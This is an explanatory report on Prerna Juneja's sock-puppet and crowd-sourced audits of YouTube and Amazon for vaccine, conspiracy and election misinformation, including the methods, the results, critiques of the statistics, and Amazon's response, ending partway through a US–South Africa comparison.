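# Prerna Juneja's audits of search and recommendation algorithms, and the case for outside scrutiny of platforms

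## How an algorithm audit works, and the first YouTube study (2019–2020)

Prerna Juneja is a computer scientist who tests, from outside the companies, whether large platforms' algorithms show users false claims. Juneja completed a doctorate at the University of Washington in 2023 and now teaches at Seattle University. This report covers four studies that Juneja published with co-authors between 2020 and 2025, three of YouTube and one of Amazon. Tanushree Mitra, who supervised the doctorate, co-authored all four.

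Each study is an algorithm audit, in which researchers systematically feed chosen inputs to a system and record its outputs. They test from the outside because the platforms keep their ranking code secret. In the doctoral dissertation *Towards Understanding and Defending Against Algorithmically Curated Misinformation*, Juneja (2023) argues that this code selects for relevance and engagement without considering whether an item is true. Even reading the code might not reveal a bias, because the bias may appear only when the algorithm runs on data about its users.

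Researchers can collect the outputs in several ways. In a scraping audit, a program downloads pages directly. This is simple but reveals little about how results vary from user to user. In a sock-puppet audit, a program runs accounts or browsers that imitate users. In a crowd-sourced audit, researchers recruit real users and collect what the platform shows them. Sock puppets give researchers the most control but are somewhat less realistic than real users. The first YouTube study used only sock puppets.

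### The procedure, step by step

In mid-2019, Hussein, Juneja and Mitra audited YouTube for *Measuring Misinformation in Video Search Platforms* (2020). Juneja was then a doctoral student at Virginia Tech (Virginia Tech, *DAC Student Spotlight*, 2019). The steps of an audit have changed little since, and their study illustrates them well.

An audit begins with topics and search queries, since nobody can test every query. Hussein and colleagues took candidates from Wikipedia's pages on conspiracy theories and kept only claims that authorities or scientific research had clearly refuted. They dropped the disappearance of Malaysia Airlines flight 370, for instance, because the official investigations were inconclusive. Google Trends, a service that shows how often people search for something, then gave them the five topics that had drawn the most YouTube searches from 2016 to 2018:

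- conspiracy theories about the attacks of 9/11
- chemtrails, the belief that aircraft deliberately spray harmful chemicals
- the flat earth
- the claim that NASA staged the moon landing
- vaccine controversies

Juneja and her colleagues compiled their search queries by combining YouTube's auto-complete suggestions with related searches from Google Trends. The final list had 49 queries, including "9/11 inside job" and "is the earth flat".

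Next the researchers create the sock puppets, and the audit tests whether differences between these accounts change the results. Personalization means a difference in results caused by who or where the user is, or by what the user did before. To test how age and gender affect results for new users, Hussein and colleagues made eight Google accounts, one for each combination of two genders and four age groups. To test the effect of location, they ran searches through machines in American states where a topic was especially popular or unpopular, such as Montana and New Jersey for the flat earth.

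The study used another 150 accounts to test the effect of past behavior. Each account first played 20 popular videos on one topic in full. Depending on the account's group, the videos all promoted the false claim, all were neutral, or all debunked it.

Everything else has to stay the same. All the bots used one version of the Firefox browser in private mode, on machines with identical hardware and operating systems. They searched at the same time so that newly uploaded videos would not change the results for some accounts but not others. In the tests of age and gender, every search came from Mountain View, California. The bots also waited 20 minutes between searches, because earlier research on Google had found that a search can affect the results of later ones for up to 11 minutes.

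The bots then saved the top 20 results from each search. For each video they played, they also saved the "Up-Next" video, which YouTube plays automatically when the current one ends, and the top five recommendations beside it. In total, they collected 56,475 videos, of which 2,943 were distinct.

People then gave every distinct video a stance label: 1 if it promotes misinformation, 0 if it is neutral, and -1 if it debunks. Videos that promoted a conspiracy theory other than the one under test also received a 1. Two of the researchers independently labeled the same 158 videos and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They then divided the rest between them. *Investigating the impact of personalization on misinformation present in algorithmically curated content* (Juneja and Mitra, 2020), a short workshop version of the study,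 reports that 462 videos promoted misinformation, 501 debunked it and 1,980 were neutral.

A list of labels still has to become a number. For recommendations the authors took the plain average. For search results, where order matters more, they used a misinformation score that gives the most weight to the top of the list. If x_r is the label of the item at rank r, and n is the length of the list, then

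score = the sum of x_r(n − r + 1) over all ranks r, divided by n(n + 1)/2

The divisor is the total of the weights, which keeps the score between -1 (every item debunks) and +1 (every item promotes). For example, if three videos are labeled 1, 0 and -1, in that order, their weights are 3, 2 and 1. The weighted sum is 3 + 0 − 1 = 2, the divisor is 6, and the score is 0.33. Reversing the list changes the score to -0.33. The plain average is 0 for both lists, even though a user who clicks on the first result gets a video promoting a false claim from the original list and a video debunking one from the reversed list.

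An audit must also separate personalization from noise, because YouTube shows different lists even to users who behave identically. Auditors usually measure this noise with a twin account, which does exactly the same things as the account it copies, so any difference between the two is noise. If a test account differs from its control no more than the control differs from its own twin, the audit has found no personalization.

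One common measure of such differences is the Jaccard index, which is the number of items two lists share divided by the number of distinct items across the two. It runs from 0 for lists with nothing in common to 1 for lists with the same contents. *An Audit of Misinformation Filter Bubbles on YouTube* (Tomlein, Pecher and colleagues, 2021) reports that, in trials, repeated runs of the same configuration had only about 70 percent of their recommended videos in common. For two lists of 20 videos, that means 14 shared out of 26 distinct, or a Jaccard index of 0.54. Tomlein, Pecher and colleagues therefore ran every scenario ten times. Hussein and colleagues had run theirs once, which makes some of their findings less certain.

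### What Hussein, Juneja and Mitra found in 2019

For new accounts, personal characteristics made no detectable difference. The authors compared the amount of misinformation in search results by gender, by age and by location, and every p-value was above 0.48. (A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the groups did not really differ; researchers usually call a result significant below 0.05.)

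Differences did appear in the recommendations to accounts that had a watch history. Juneja counts eight significant comparisons by gender, and in seven of them male accounts received more promoting videos than female accounts. In four of those seven, the male accounts had watched only neutral videos. Age mattered in two comparisons, but neither supported the expectation that older users would receive more misinformation. Location mattered in one comparison, where accounts in Ohio that had watched moon-landing conspiracy videos received more recommendations for such videos than accounts in Georgia.

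These demographic findings are weaker than their p-values suggest. For each topic and stance of the videos watched, the study used only one account per combination of gender and age. The most striking gender result, that men over 50 received more flat-earth videos than women over 50 (p = 0.00000066), therefore compares just two accounts. The test treats each recommended video as an independent observation, which it is not, and without twin accounts we can't tell how much the recommendations to two identical accounts would have differed. The dissertation still identifies men who watch neutral videos as a vulnerable group, a conclusion that would need many more accounts to support.

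Watch history had a broader effect, and it is the finding for which the study became known. The authors were looking for a filter bubble, the pattern in which engaging with misinformation brings more of it in later recommendations. In the workshop paper, Juneja and Mitra report one for every topic except vaccines. Their own results by topic are more mixed:

- On 9/11, accounts that had watched promoting videos received more promoting recommendations than both other groups, in Up-Next and in the top five alike.
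- Chemtrails followed much the same pattern.
- On the flat earth, the two lists disagreed. Accounts with a promoting history received more misinformation than those with a debunking history in Up-Next, but less than either other group in the top five.
- On the moon landing, accounts that had watched promoting videos did not differ significantly from those that had watched debunking ones.
- On vaccines the effect ran backwards, and accounts that had watched anti-vaccine videos received more debunking recommendations than the others.

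The evidence for a filter bubble is clear on two of the five topics. On vaccines, only 1.2 percent of the top-five recommendations and 0.5 percent of the Up-Next videos promoted vaccine hesitancy.

Watch history had almost no effect on search results. The one exception was again vaccines, where searches from accounts that had watched anti-vaccine videos returned more of them. But the p-value was 0.04, which would not be significant after correcting for the five topics tested, and the difference disappeared under the rank-weighted score.

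The results also varied by topic. Chemtrail queries returned the most misinformation in search, and 9/11 videos led to the most in recommendations. Juneja points out that YouTube had promised in 2019 to reduce misinformation on subjects such as 9/11, the flat earth and medicine, and infers that the company was adjusting its algorithms topic by topic in response to press criticism. The low figures for vaccines fit this explanation well, but the high figures for 9/11 recommendations do not. Outside auditors also cannot observe the adjustments themselves.

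### The re-audit of March 2021

YouTube announced further measures against conspiracy videos in 2020. To see whether anything had improved, Tomlein and colleagues at the Kempelen Institute in Slovakia repeated parts of the study from March 2 to 31, 2021. They kept the five topics, the labeling scheme and the scores, and reused some of the queries and all the 2019 seed videos they could still get. Their bots watched 40 promoting videos on a topic instead of 20, and then 40 debunking ones, to test whether a user could get out of a filter bubble as well as into one.

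Across all topics, the average score of the search results moved from -0.46 to -0.42 and that of the recommendations from -0.07 to -0.04, but neither change was significant. The table gives the scores by topic after the accounts had watched promoting videos, and lower scores are better.

| Topic | Search, 2019 | Search, 2021 | Recommendations, 2019 | Recommendations, 2021 | Significant change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
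| 9/11 | -0.16 | -0.06 | 0.14 | 0.26 | None |
| Chemtrails | -0.20 | -0.47 | 0.05 | 0.03 | None |
| Flat earth | -0.58 | -0.41 | -0.16 | -0.15 | None |
| Moon landing | -0.60 | -0.59 | -0.08 | -0.32 | Recommendations better |
| Vaccination | -0.80 | -0.63 | -0.28 | 0.00 | Both worse |

Vaccination was the only topic that became significantly worse, in both search results and recommendations. Debunking videos fell from 85 to 61 percent of its search results, and neutral videos mostly replaced them. Among its recommendations, debunking videos fell from 29 to 9 percent, while promoting videos rose from 1 to 8 percent. Promoting videos also rose from 18 to 27 percent of recommendations on the 9/11 topic, but that change was not statistically significant. *Assessing enactment of content regulation policies* (2023), by Juneja, Bhuiyan and Mitra, cites the re-audit as evidence that recommendations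 had worsened on vaccination, and these figures support that claim.

All the search scores in the table are below zero, which means YouTube's search results leaned toward debunking in both years, even for accounts that had watched conspiracy videos.

Tomlein and colleagues suspect that new content, rather than YouTube's algorithms, explains most of the changes. The pandemic had brought many new videos about vaccines, a single channel accounted for much of the new flat-earth material, and some chemtrail searches now turned up a Lana Del Rey song with "chemtrails" in its title. The labels are another source of error. When the group relabeled the 2019 seed videos, its agreement with the original labels was 0.688, compared with 0.815 among its own members.

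The re-audit also improved on the 2019 test for filter bubbles by measuring the same accounts before and after they watched any videos. Search showed no filter bubble, and its average score improved slightly. The average score for recommendations worsened from -0.07 to 0.01. The change was significant for 9/11, where the share of videos promoting misinformation rose from 14 to 43 percent, and for vaccination, where it rose from 2 to 13 percent. After the bots watched the debunking videos, the average fell to -0.27, lower than at the start.

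The speed of this recovery complicates the idea of a bubble. For a longer version of the study, *Auditing YouTube's Recommendation Algorithm for Misinformation Filter Bubbles*, Srba, Moro and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier to label the videos that nobody had labeled by hand. This let them follow the recommendations from one video to the next. On most topics, the number of debunking recommendations jumped after the first debunking video, which suggests that YouTube's recommendations depended heavily on what the user had just watched and much less on their earlier viewing history.

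The 2019 study could not separate these two influences because its bots collected recommendations from the pages of the videos they were watching. An account with a history of watching promoting videos was therefore also watching one at the time. Some of what Hussein and colleagues attributed to watch history may come from YouTube placing similar videos side by side. That cannot be the whole explanation, since Srba and colleagues saw the same jump on the home page, where no video is playing.

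### How long audit results stay valid

In the less than two years between the two YouTube audits, YouTube's results worsened most on the topic where it had performed best in 2019. Work on TikTok suggests that it is normal for audit results to go out of date this quickly. In January and February 2025, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues tried to repeat earlier sock-puppet audits of TikTok (*Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, 2025). One of those audits, by Boeker and Urman, was more than three and a half years old. Getting the audits to run again took about nine person-months. Published code was incomplete or no longer available, the structure of TikTok's web pages kept changing, and about one video in four was now an advertisement. TikTok banned five of the bots toward the end of the audit and another 15 afterwards.

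Boeker and Urman had found that following a creator influenced a user's feed the most, but in 2025 the strongest influence was how long the user watched a video. The feeds were also noisier. Two accounts that behaved identically had feeds that were on average 10 percent similar, compared with 35 percent in the older study. Mosnar and colleagues calculated this similarity with a Jaccard index of the videos' hashtags, and they warn that the choice of measure can determine the result. Feeds from different countries looked almost unrelated by this strict index, but were about 65 percent alike when two videos counted as similar if they shared a single hashtag.

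Some of the older findings may have been wrong from the start. In one earlier design, the bots watched the videos they were supposed to like for less time than the ones they were supposed to ignore. Mosnar and colleagues also requested their own bots' data from TikTok under European privacy law and found that most of the likes and follows were missing. The bots had used TikTok's website, as most TikTok audits have, and actions there apparently did not register as they do in the mobile app. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) describes a method for testing the app instead.

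Newer audits continue to contradict older ones. For *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026), Pecher, Tuna and colleagues ran 68 accounts in September 2025 and January 2026, using a language model to decide which videos each account watched and liked. On topics prone to misinformation, including vaccines, TikTok tended to steer the accounts toward neutral videos. On American politics, the feeds drifted toward left-leaning content, whereas several earlier audits had found a push to the right. Pecher, Tuna and colleagues think events in the US may explain the difference.

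Audit results go out of date quickly, so later researchers need the original data to work out what has changed. Hussein and colleagues published their videos with the labels, which let Tomlein's group tell for which topics the results had changed and by how much. Mosnar and colleagues could not determine whether TikTok's algorithm had changed or only the content, because the earlier auditors had not released the videos their bots were shown.

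## Vaccine misinformation on Amazon (2020–2021)

The second audit, which followed one of YouTube, examined Amazon, which had received little of the scrutiny that social media platforms faced over health misinformation. *Auditing E-Commerce Platforms for Algorithmically Curated Vaccine Misinformation* (Juneja and Mitra, 2021) measured how much health misinformation Amazon showed to people searching for vaccine products.

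A store can rank misinformation highly simply because it sells. Amazon (2019) wrote in a letter to Adam Schiff, a Democratic congressman from California, that its rankings depend on factors such as a product's title and description, its price, and how often customers have bought it, but did not mention accuracy. Authors also choose their books' categories, so a book claiming that juice cures cancer can reach first place in Amazon's oncology section, as the misinformation researcher Renée DiResta explains in Michigan Public's *An Anti-Vaccine Book Tops Amazon's COVID Search Results. Lawmakers Call Foul* (2021).

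### Searches without an account

The first experiment used no accounts, to avoid personalized results. From May 2 to 16, 2020, bots entered 48 queries into Amazon every day, each time from a browser window with no history. The queries covered ten topics, including flu shots, the HPV vaccine and Andrew Wakefield, the former doctor behind the discredited claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism.

The bots saved the top ten results under each of five sort orders: "featured" (the default), average customer review, price from low to high, price from high to low, and newest arrivals. Over 15 days they collected 36,000 results, covering 3,180 distinct products. From the product pages of the top three results, the researchers also recorded the first product in each of five kinds of recommendation, such as "Frequently bought together," which added 16,815 recommendations.

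### Labeling 4,997 products

The two experiments yielded 4,997 distinct products. To develop a labeling scheme, Juneja studied a sample of 200. Six researchers then tried the scheme on 32 of them and discussed every label, repeating the process three times before they agreed. The final scheme has the same three stance labels as the YouTube study, plus four codes, all counted as 0 in the calculations, for products that are unrelated to health, are in another language, are no longer available, or have too little information to judge.

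Juneja labeled 3,367 products. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, labeled the other 1,630 after getting a perfect score on a test. Three workers judged each product, and the majority decided. At least two of the three agreed on 97.9 percent of these products, which is a lenient measure of agreement, and Juneja labeled the remaining 34. For the two-thirds of products that Juneja labeled alone, the paper gives no measure of agreement comparable to the kappa of 0.80 in the YouTube study.

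The labels also cover more than vaccines, so the percentages describe several kinds of health misinformation in vaccine searches. A product received a 1 if it opposed vaccination, promoted homeopathy as an alternative to medicine, or was a supplement with unapproved claims to cure a disease. One of the seven "promoting" books in the second experiment was *Herbal Antibiotics*. But Juneja and Mitra labeled all medicines neutral without checking their claims, so they regard their count of promoting products as a minimum.

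### Input, output and rank bias

A search engine can favor misinformation by choosing which products to list or by the order in which it lists them. To separate the two, Juneja and Mitra borrowed three measures from research on political bias in Twitter searches:

- Input bias is the plain average of the stance labels in a list.
- Output bias takes the order into account. For each rank, one averages the labels from the top of the list down to that rank. The output bias is the average of all these averages.
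- Rank bias is the output bias minus the input bias, which leaves only the effect of the order.

The table works through two lists of the same three products, one promoting, one neutral and one debunking.

| Labels, from the top | Average of first 1 | Average of first 2 | Average of all 3 | Input bias | Output bias | Rank bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, -1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
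| -1, 0, 1 | -1 | -0.5 | 0 | 0 | -0.5 | -0.5 |

Output bias, like the misinformation score from the YouTube study, gives higher-ranked results more weight, so even a balanced list can score as biased because of its order. Output bias favors the top of the list more strongly. In a list of ten, the first result carries 29 percent of the weight in output bias, compared with 18 percent in the misinformation score.

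### What the searches returned

The most widely quoted result is that 10.47 percent of the search results promoted misinformation, while 8.99 percent debunked it. These appear to be shares of the 3,180 distinct products, not of the 36,000 results the bots collected. A book that ranked first every day for two weeks counts no more than a shirt that appeared once in tenth place. The figures therefore describe the range of products Amazon returned, not how often a customer would have seen misinformation.

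Juneja and Mitra report that the average label for recommendations was 0.109 across the 1,853 distinct products but 0.417 across all 16,815 recommendations. An average of 0.417 is possible only if at least 41.7 percent of the recommendations promoted misinformation, although only 12.95 percent of the distinct products did. This means that a fairly small set of products that promoted misinformation was recommended repeatedly.

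The results also depended on the choice of queries. Some of the 48 queries, such as "anti vaccine books," were explicit searches for misinformation and naturally returned a lot of it. Juneja and Mitra acknowledge that they did not analyze neutral queries separately, but they found two neutral queries among the 20 worst combinations of query and sort order. The query "vaccine" had an output bias of 0.99, the score of a list with nine products promoting misinformation followed by a neutral one. "Varicella vaccine" (chickenpox) had 0.79.

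Both of those scores come from sorting by average customer review, which a user has to select. This order had the highest output bias of the five, probably because people who buy anti-vaccine books rate them highly. The seven promoting books that Juneja and Mitra picked for their second experiment had ratings of 4.7 to 4.9 stars, and the seven debunking books had 4.2 to 4.7. Sorting by rating can therefore put such books at the top even if Amazon does not favor misinformation.

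The default order is better evidence about Amazon's own choices. Under it, Amazon listed more products promoting misinformation than debunking it for most topics (positive input bias) and tended to place the promoting products higher for six of the ten (positive rank bias). "Vaccination" had the highest output bias, at 0.63. Only the "newest arrivals" order leaned toward debunking overall. Juneja and Mitra suggest that better products may have come onto the market recently. They had no data on how many customers use that order.

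Recommendations on the pages of products that promoted vaccine misinformation contained more misinformation than those on other pages. In four of the five kinds of recommendation, the pages of products that debunked misinformation also led to more of it than the pages of neutral products. A customer looking at a book that defended vaccines could find books that attacked them on the same page. Sponsored recommendations, which are advertisements, included 98 distinct products that promoted misinformation.

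### Forty accounts with different habits

The second experiment ran from August 12 to 18, 2020, and tested whether a customer's behavior changes what Amazon shows. Each of 36 accounts repeated one of six actions every day for a week:

- searching for a book
- searching for a book and clicking on it
- doing both and then adding the book to the cart
- doing both and then marking the book's top positive review as helpful
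- following an author or other contributor
- searching for a book on Google

Each account dealt only with products or contributors of one stance (promoting, neutral or debunking). Two accounts carried out each combination of action and stance. The remaining four were two control accounts with no such history and their twins. The researchers avoided buying products or writing fake reviews because this could have affected sellers and other customers.

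The accounts' histories made little or no difference to auto-complete suggestions or to search results under the three non-default sort orders tested. Under the default order, which customers see unless they change it, even a control account and its twin rarely received matching results. Their Jaccard index, which measures the overlap between two lists, was below 0.8. Kendall's tau, which compares the order of two lists and equals 1 when they match, was below 0.2. Because of this noise, the study could not establish whether Amazon personalizes its default search results.

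Homepages changed once an account had clicked on a book. Accounts that clicked on books promoting vaccine misinformation, with or without marking reviews as helpful, saw more misinformation each day. By the fourth day, every product the researchers analyzed on these accounts' homepages promoted it. This was at most four products per homepage, because they analyzed only the first two in each type of recommendation, and an account that had added nothing to its cart could see at most two types.

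Accounts that added books promoting misinformation to the cart saw less misinformation on their homepages than accounts that only clicked on them. Juneja and Mitra conclude that Amazon promotes misinformation more heavily to customers who have shown interest but no intention to buy. The difference may have a simpler explanation, because adding a book to the cart triggers an extra type of recommendation, "Inspired by your shopping trends," and the products in it may have lowered the average. The paper combines all recommendation types in its analysis and reports no statistical test comparing clicking with adding to the cart.

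The tests the paper does report look stronger than they are. For each action that changed the homepage, Juneja and Mitra compared the three stances and found p-values of around 0.0000001, with a sample size of 42. The 42 appears to be six accounts multiplied by seven days. The days are not independent observations, because an account's homepage each day depends on what the account did earlier in the week. If each account counted only once, the same test could not have given a p-value below 0.067, even with the three groups perfectly separated. The pattern on the homepages is striking, but it comes from two accounts per group.

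The choice of books also affects the comparison. The neutral books were mostly about pregnancy, babies and autism, so the absence of vaccine misinformation from those accounts' homepages is unsurprising. The comparison between books promoting misinformation and books debunking it is fairer, since most books in both groups were about vaccines. The homepages of accounts with debunking books showed slightly more misinformation than debunking content for the first three days, and more debunking content after that.

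Juneja and Mitra also report a filter bubble on product pages and on the pages that appear after a customer adds something to the cart. Only the homepage results avoid the weakness of the 2019 YouTube results. On the other two kinds of page, the accounts were looking at different books, and the first experiment had already found that products promoting misinformation lead to more of them even when the visitor has no history.

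Juneja and Mitra concede that few real customers would add only products containing misinformation to their carts for seven days in a row, as the test accounts did. The accounts also never switched stance, so the experiment could not measure how quickly a customer's homepage would recover.

### The remedies proposed to Amazon

Juneja and Mitra proposed that Amazon start by warning its customers. It could add a meter to vaccine searches showing how much misinformation the results contain, with links to encyclopedias beside it, and display a message when an author is a known opponent of vaccines. They also mentioned the "extreme" short-term option of banning anti-vaccine products or disabling searches for them.

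In the longer term, they wanted Amazon to change its algorithms so that misinformation lowers a product's ranking in search results and recommendations. They also asked it to stop accepting payment to promote such books, to set minimum quality standards, and to have experts check health products, which could then carry a "verified claims" tag.

Most of these measures would require Amazon to decide what each product claims and whether those claims are false, as Juneja and the workers did by hand. The company sells millions of products, so Juneja and Mitra suggested starting with the most popular vaccine topics. A warning attached to an author would be easier to apply, but it would also cover any accurate books by that author.

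### What Amazon did

Juneja and Mitra overstated the case when they wrote that Amazon had taken no concrete steps against anti-vaccine content. In its 2019 letter to Schiff, Amazon said it had removed some Prime Video titles that broke its guidelines and corrected the categories of books opposed to vaccination. But it had no rule about vaccine content, and it defended offering "a variety of viewpoints" by pointing to the history of book censorship. It also confirmed that a small number of authors and publishers had paid to advertise books about vaccination.

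Amazon changed its treatment of these books in March 2021, two months after the audit came out. The evidence comes from internal emails that the House Judiciary Committee obtained by subpoena. *Amazon Bowed to White House Pressure to Suppress Books* (O'Neil, 2024) reported on the emails in February 2024, and the committee's Republican staff gave a fuller account that May in *The Censorship-Industrial Complex* (House Judiciary Committee, 2024).

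On March 2, 2021, Andy Slavitt, an adviser to President Biden on COVID-19, emailed Amazon to complain about "propaganda and misinformation" in its store. White House staff had searched for "vaccines" and sent Amazon a screenshot of the results. Amazon first responded by showing a link to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on more searches. It decided not to change the results by hand that day, partly because this would be "too visible."

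The next day, the head of the books team approved a "Do Not Promote" label for anti-vaccine books, to make them less visible without removing them from sale. Amazon had applied the label to 43 products by March 9, when it met with White House officials. For comparison, about 210 of the products promoting misinformation in the audit's searches were books or Kindle editions, although some concerned other health topics.

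The staff report presents the label as the result of government coercion. The emails partly support this, since one employee wrote that "the impetus for this request is criticism from the Biden Administration." However, Amazon's vice president of public policy testified that the company had already been considering the policy for about a month and that the books team favored it. By that account, the White House sped up a decision Amazon was already moving toward. The committee's account does not mention the audit, and the timing alone is no reason to credit the audit with the decision.

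In a letter to Amazon on September 8, 2021, Schiff (2021) cited the audit twice, once for its finding that over 10 percent of results for vaccine searches contained health misinformation. Schiff asked how Amazon kept its recommendations from promoting false health claims and complained that its content guidelines still did not mention vaccine misinformation. The same day, Senator Elizabeth Warren's office announced a similar letter based on searches by her own staff (*Warren Investigation Finds Amazon Provides Consumers With COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation*, 2021).

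Anti-vaccine books were still easy to find six months after Amazon introduced the label. On September 9, a book by Joseph Mercola, a physician known for false claims about vaccines, came first in NPR's search for "COVID-19" and third for "vaccine," according to Michigan Public. Amazon responded that it constantly checks its books against its guidelines and links to CDC advice on relevant searches. GeekWire reported in *COVID-19 conspiracy books still featured on Amazon months after inquiries from lawmakers* that on December 10, Mercola's book was still among the top four results for "COVID-19" and a search for "vaccine" returned a book calling vaccines a medical fraud.

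These were single searches, so they can't show whether misinformation had become less common overall since 2020, which would require repeating the original 48 queries. The emails about Amazon that the committee quotes end on March 12, 2021, when employees were still debating further steps. They don't show how many books the label eventually covered or how long Amazon kept using it.

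## Real users and a second country: two later YouTube audits (2022–2025)

The bots in the 2019 YouTube audit had watched only 20 videos, all on a single topic. Real accounts have years of varied viewing history and often dozens of subscriptions, and YouTube may treat them differently. *Assessing enactment of content regulation policies* names this as the main weakness of sock-puppet audits. For that study, Juneja, Bhuiyan and Mitra examined real people's accounts for false claims about the 2020 US presidential election.

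In December 2020, YouTube began removing videos that claimed mass fraud had changed the result of that year's US presidential election. The audit tested how well YouTube was enforcing this policy about two years after the election, when some candidates were still repeating the claim.

### Ninety-nine people and a browser extension

Juneja and her co-authors recruited 99 Americans through Twitter and Mechanical Turk: 39 Democrats, 34 independents and 26 Republicans. All said they used YouTube for election news. Each installed TubeCapture, a Chrome extension that ran in the background for nine days.

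Each day, the extension opened YouTube in two windows, one signed in to the participant's account and one private ("incognito"), where YouTube says it does not personalize. In both, the extension ran 88 searches and collected five up-next trails. To collect a trail, it played a starting video (the "seed") for two minutes, clicked on the up-next video, and repeated this until it had followed five recommendations.

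The queries came from Google Trends and from uploaders' tags on videos about voter fraud. The seed videos came from a dataset of about 12,000 that people had shared on Twitter while arguing about fraud. About a quarter were no longer available on YouTube. From the most viewed of the rest, the researchers chose 15 that promoted the false claims, 15 neutral ones and 15 that debunked them.

Every participant's extension played promoting seeds on days 1 to 3, neutral seeds on days 4 to 6 and debunking seeds on days 7 to 9. After each stage, it deleted the search and watch history it had created. The deletions were meant to keep one stage from affecting the next and to avoid leaving participants with more misinformation in their recommendations than before.

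The design is a compromise between auditing with bots and observing real users. It used participants' real accounts and histories, but the participants did not choose any of the searches or videos.

### A mostly favorable result

Search results were nearly the same in both windows, and the participants' politics made no significant difference. For 84 of the 88 queries, the average misinformation score leaned toward debunking. The four exceptions were "voting machine fraud," "ballots in garbage," "ballots thrown out" and "stop the seal," apparently a misspelling of the slogan "stop the steal."

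Results for queries about fraud leaned further toward debunking than results for general queries such as "presidential election 2020." The authors infer that YouTube had given more attention to the fraud queries. But ordinary election coverage counts as neutral, so results for general queries would score closer to zero even if YouTube treated all queries alike.

The participants' histories greatly changed which videos appeared in their up-next trails, but the amount of misinformation in the trails did not differ significantly between the two windows (p = 0.53).

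The authors still report a filter bubble, because trails with promoting seeds had the highest misinformation scores and trails with debunking seeds the lowest. They also report that fewer than 2 percent of the steps in any group's trails went from one promoting video to another. This is partly because most steps began at a neutral or irrelevant video. In the trails with promoting seeds, a step that began at a promoting video led to another promoting video about 2 percent of the time for Democrats, 4 percent for Republicans and 8 percent for independents. In the trails with debunking seeds, about half of the steps that began at a debunking video led to another debunking video.

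The paper's percentages for each type of step also make it possible to work out what share of the recommended videos promoted or debunked the claims, leaving out the seeds:

| Seed video | Recommendations | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promoting | Promoting | 1.8% | 2.6% | 4.2% |
| Promoting | Debunking | 8.5% | 5.5% | 6.2% |
| Neutral | Promoting | 3.3% | 4.6% | 5.1% |
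| Neutral | Debunking | 5.8% | 3.6% | 5.7% |
| Debunking | Promoting | 0.9% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Debunking | Debunking | 25.1% | 22.8% | 25.9% |

Even after a promoting seed, all three groups received more debunking videos than promoting ones. Yet the paper gives these trails positive scores, which makes sense only if the scores include the seed video the researchers chose. Promoting seeds led to more misinformation than debunking seeds, but neutral seeds led to the most, so these results are weak evidence for a misinformation filter bubble.

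The debunking trails look much more like a bubble, though this may be due more to the channel than to the videos' stance. Many of the debunking seeds came from late-night comedy shows, and YouTube often recommended more videos from the same show. Trails that started with *Last Week Tonight* included, on average, fewer than one other channel across five recommendations.

The study concludes that YouTube had largely succeeded in search but could still improve its recommendations.

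### Weaknesses of the election audit

The order of the stages never varied, so the study cannot fully separate the effect of a seed's stance from the effect of its place in the sequence. Deleting the history should have prevented any carry-over, but Juneja checked this on only a few queries and videos. Any remaining influence from the promoting videos of the first three days would have added misinformation to the neutral stage, where the rate was highest. The neutral seeds may also have contributed to that high rate, since at least one came from Fox News, the channel that supplied the most promoting videos in the trails.

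The study also had no twin accounts, so some of what the authors call personalization may be noise. They report a single test of misinformation in the two windows, apparently covering all the trails together. If personalization increased misinformation after some seeds and reduced it after others, the effects could have canceled out.

Labeling is a further source of error. The extension collected about 47,000 distinct videos, too many to watch, so the authors trained a classifier on 1,741 videos that people had labeled. The classifier was 91 percent accurate. It marked 431 videos, under 1 percent of the total, as promoting misinformation, and 92 percent as irrelevant. A 9 percent error rate across the whole collection would mean about 4,200 wrong labels, nearly ten times the number of videos marked as promoting misinformation. Most of those errors might not involve misinformation, but the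 paper gives no separate error rate for the promoting videos.

Juneja and an assistant first labeled 196 videos by hand and still disagreed on a third of them after several discussions. Seven researchers then helped refine the labeling rules, with advice from a specialist in election misinformation. All the annotators and the specialist leaned left or center-left, according to the paper. The annotators' instructions told them to consider a channel's bias, and the classifier also used each channel's political leaning. Coming from Fox News therefore made a video more likely to count as promoting misinformation, which weakens the finding that Fox supplied the most misinformation.

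The homepage results are unusable as printed. The formula subtracts the score after a trail from the score before it, so a positive number should mean that misinformation fell, but the paper reports positive numbers as a rise.

### COVID-19 searches in the United States and South Africa

Like most earlier work, the election audit covered only Americans. The first YouTube study found that location made no detectable difference to new accounts' search results, but it compared only American states. *Algorithmic Behaviors Across Regions* (Jung, Juneja and Mitra, 2025), led by Hayoung Jung of the University of Washington, compared the United States with South Africa, using searches about COVID-19.

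Jung and colleagues went back to sock puppets, running 12 bots, one pair of twins in each of six cities: Los Angeles, Houston, Jacksonville, Johannesburg, Durban and Cape Town. Giving a bot false GPS coordinates did not work, because YouTube located it by its IP address. The team therefore rented IP addresses in the six cities, and found only one affordable provider that covered all three South African cities.

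PesaCheck, an African fact-checking organization, chose eight topics and supplied 362 videos about them, along with search terms. The researchers compiled 48 queries from these materials, six per topic. For ten days, from January 30 to February 9, 2023, each bot entered every query under four sort orders and saved the top 50 results. This produced about 915,000 results but only 10,139 distinct videos.

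To label them, the authors trained a classifier on videos that Jung and Mechanical Turk workers had labeled. It was 71 percent accurate with five categories. Merging all videos that neither promoted nor debunked misinformation into one category raised accuracy to 85 percent. Jung also labeled the 185 videos about 5G that the classifier had labeled and found nearly the same difference between the countries, though this check covered only one topic.

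Across all queries and sort orders, 31.55 percent of the top ten results promoted misinformation, 36.03 percent debunked it, and the rest did neither. The balance depended heavily on the sort order. Results sorted by relevance, YouTube's default, leaned toward debunking in both countries, with average scores of -0.26 in the United States and -0.21 in South Africa. Results sorted by view count also leaned toward debunking. Only results sorted by upload date (0.09 in both countries) or rating (0.16 and 0.15) leaned toward misinformation.

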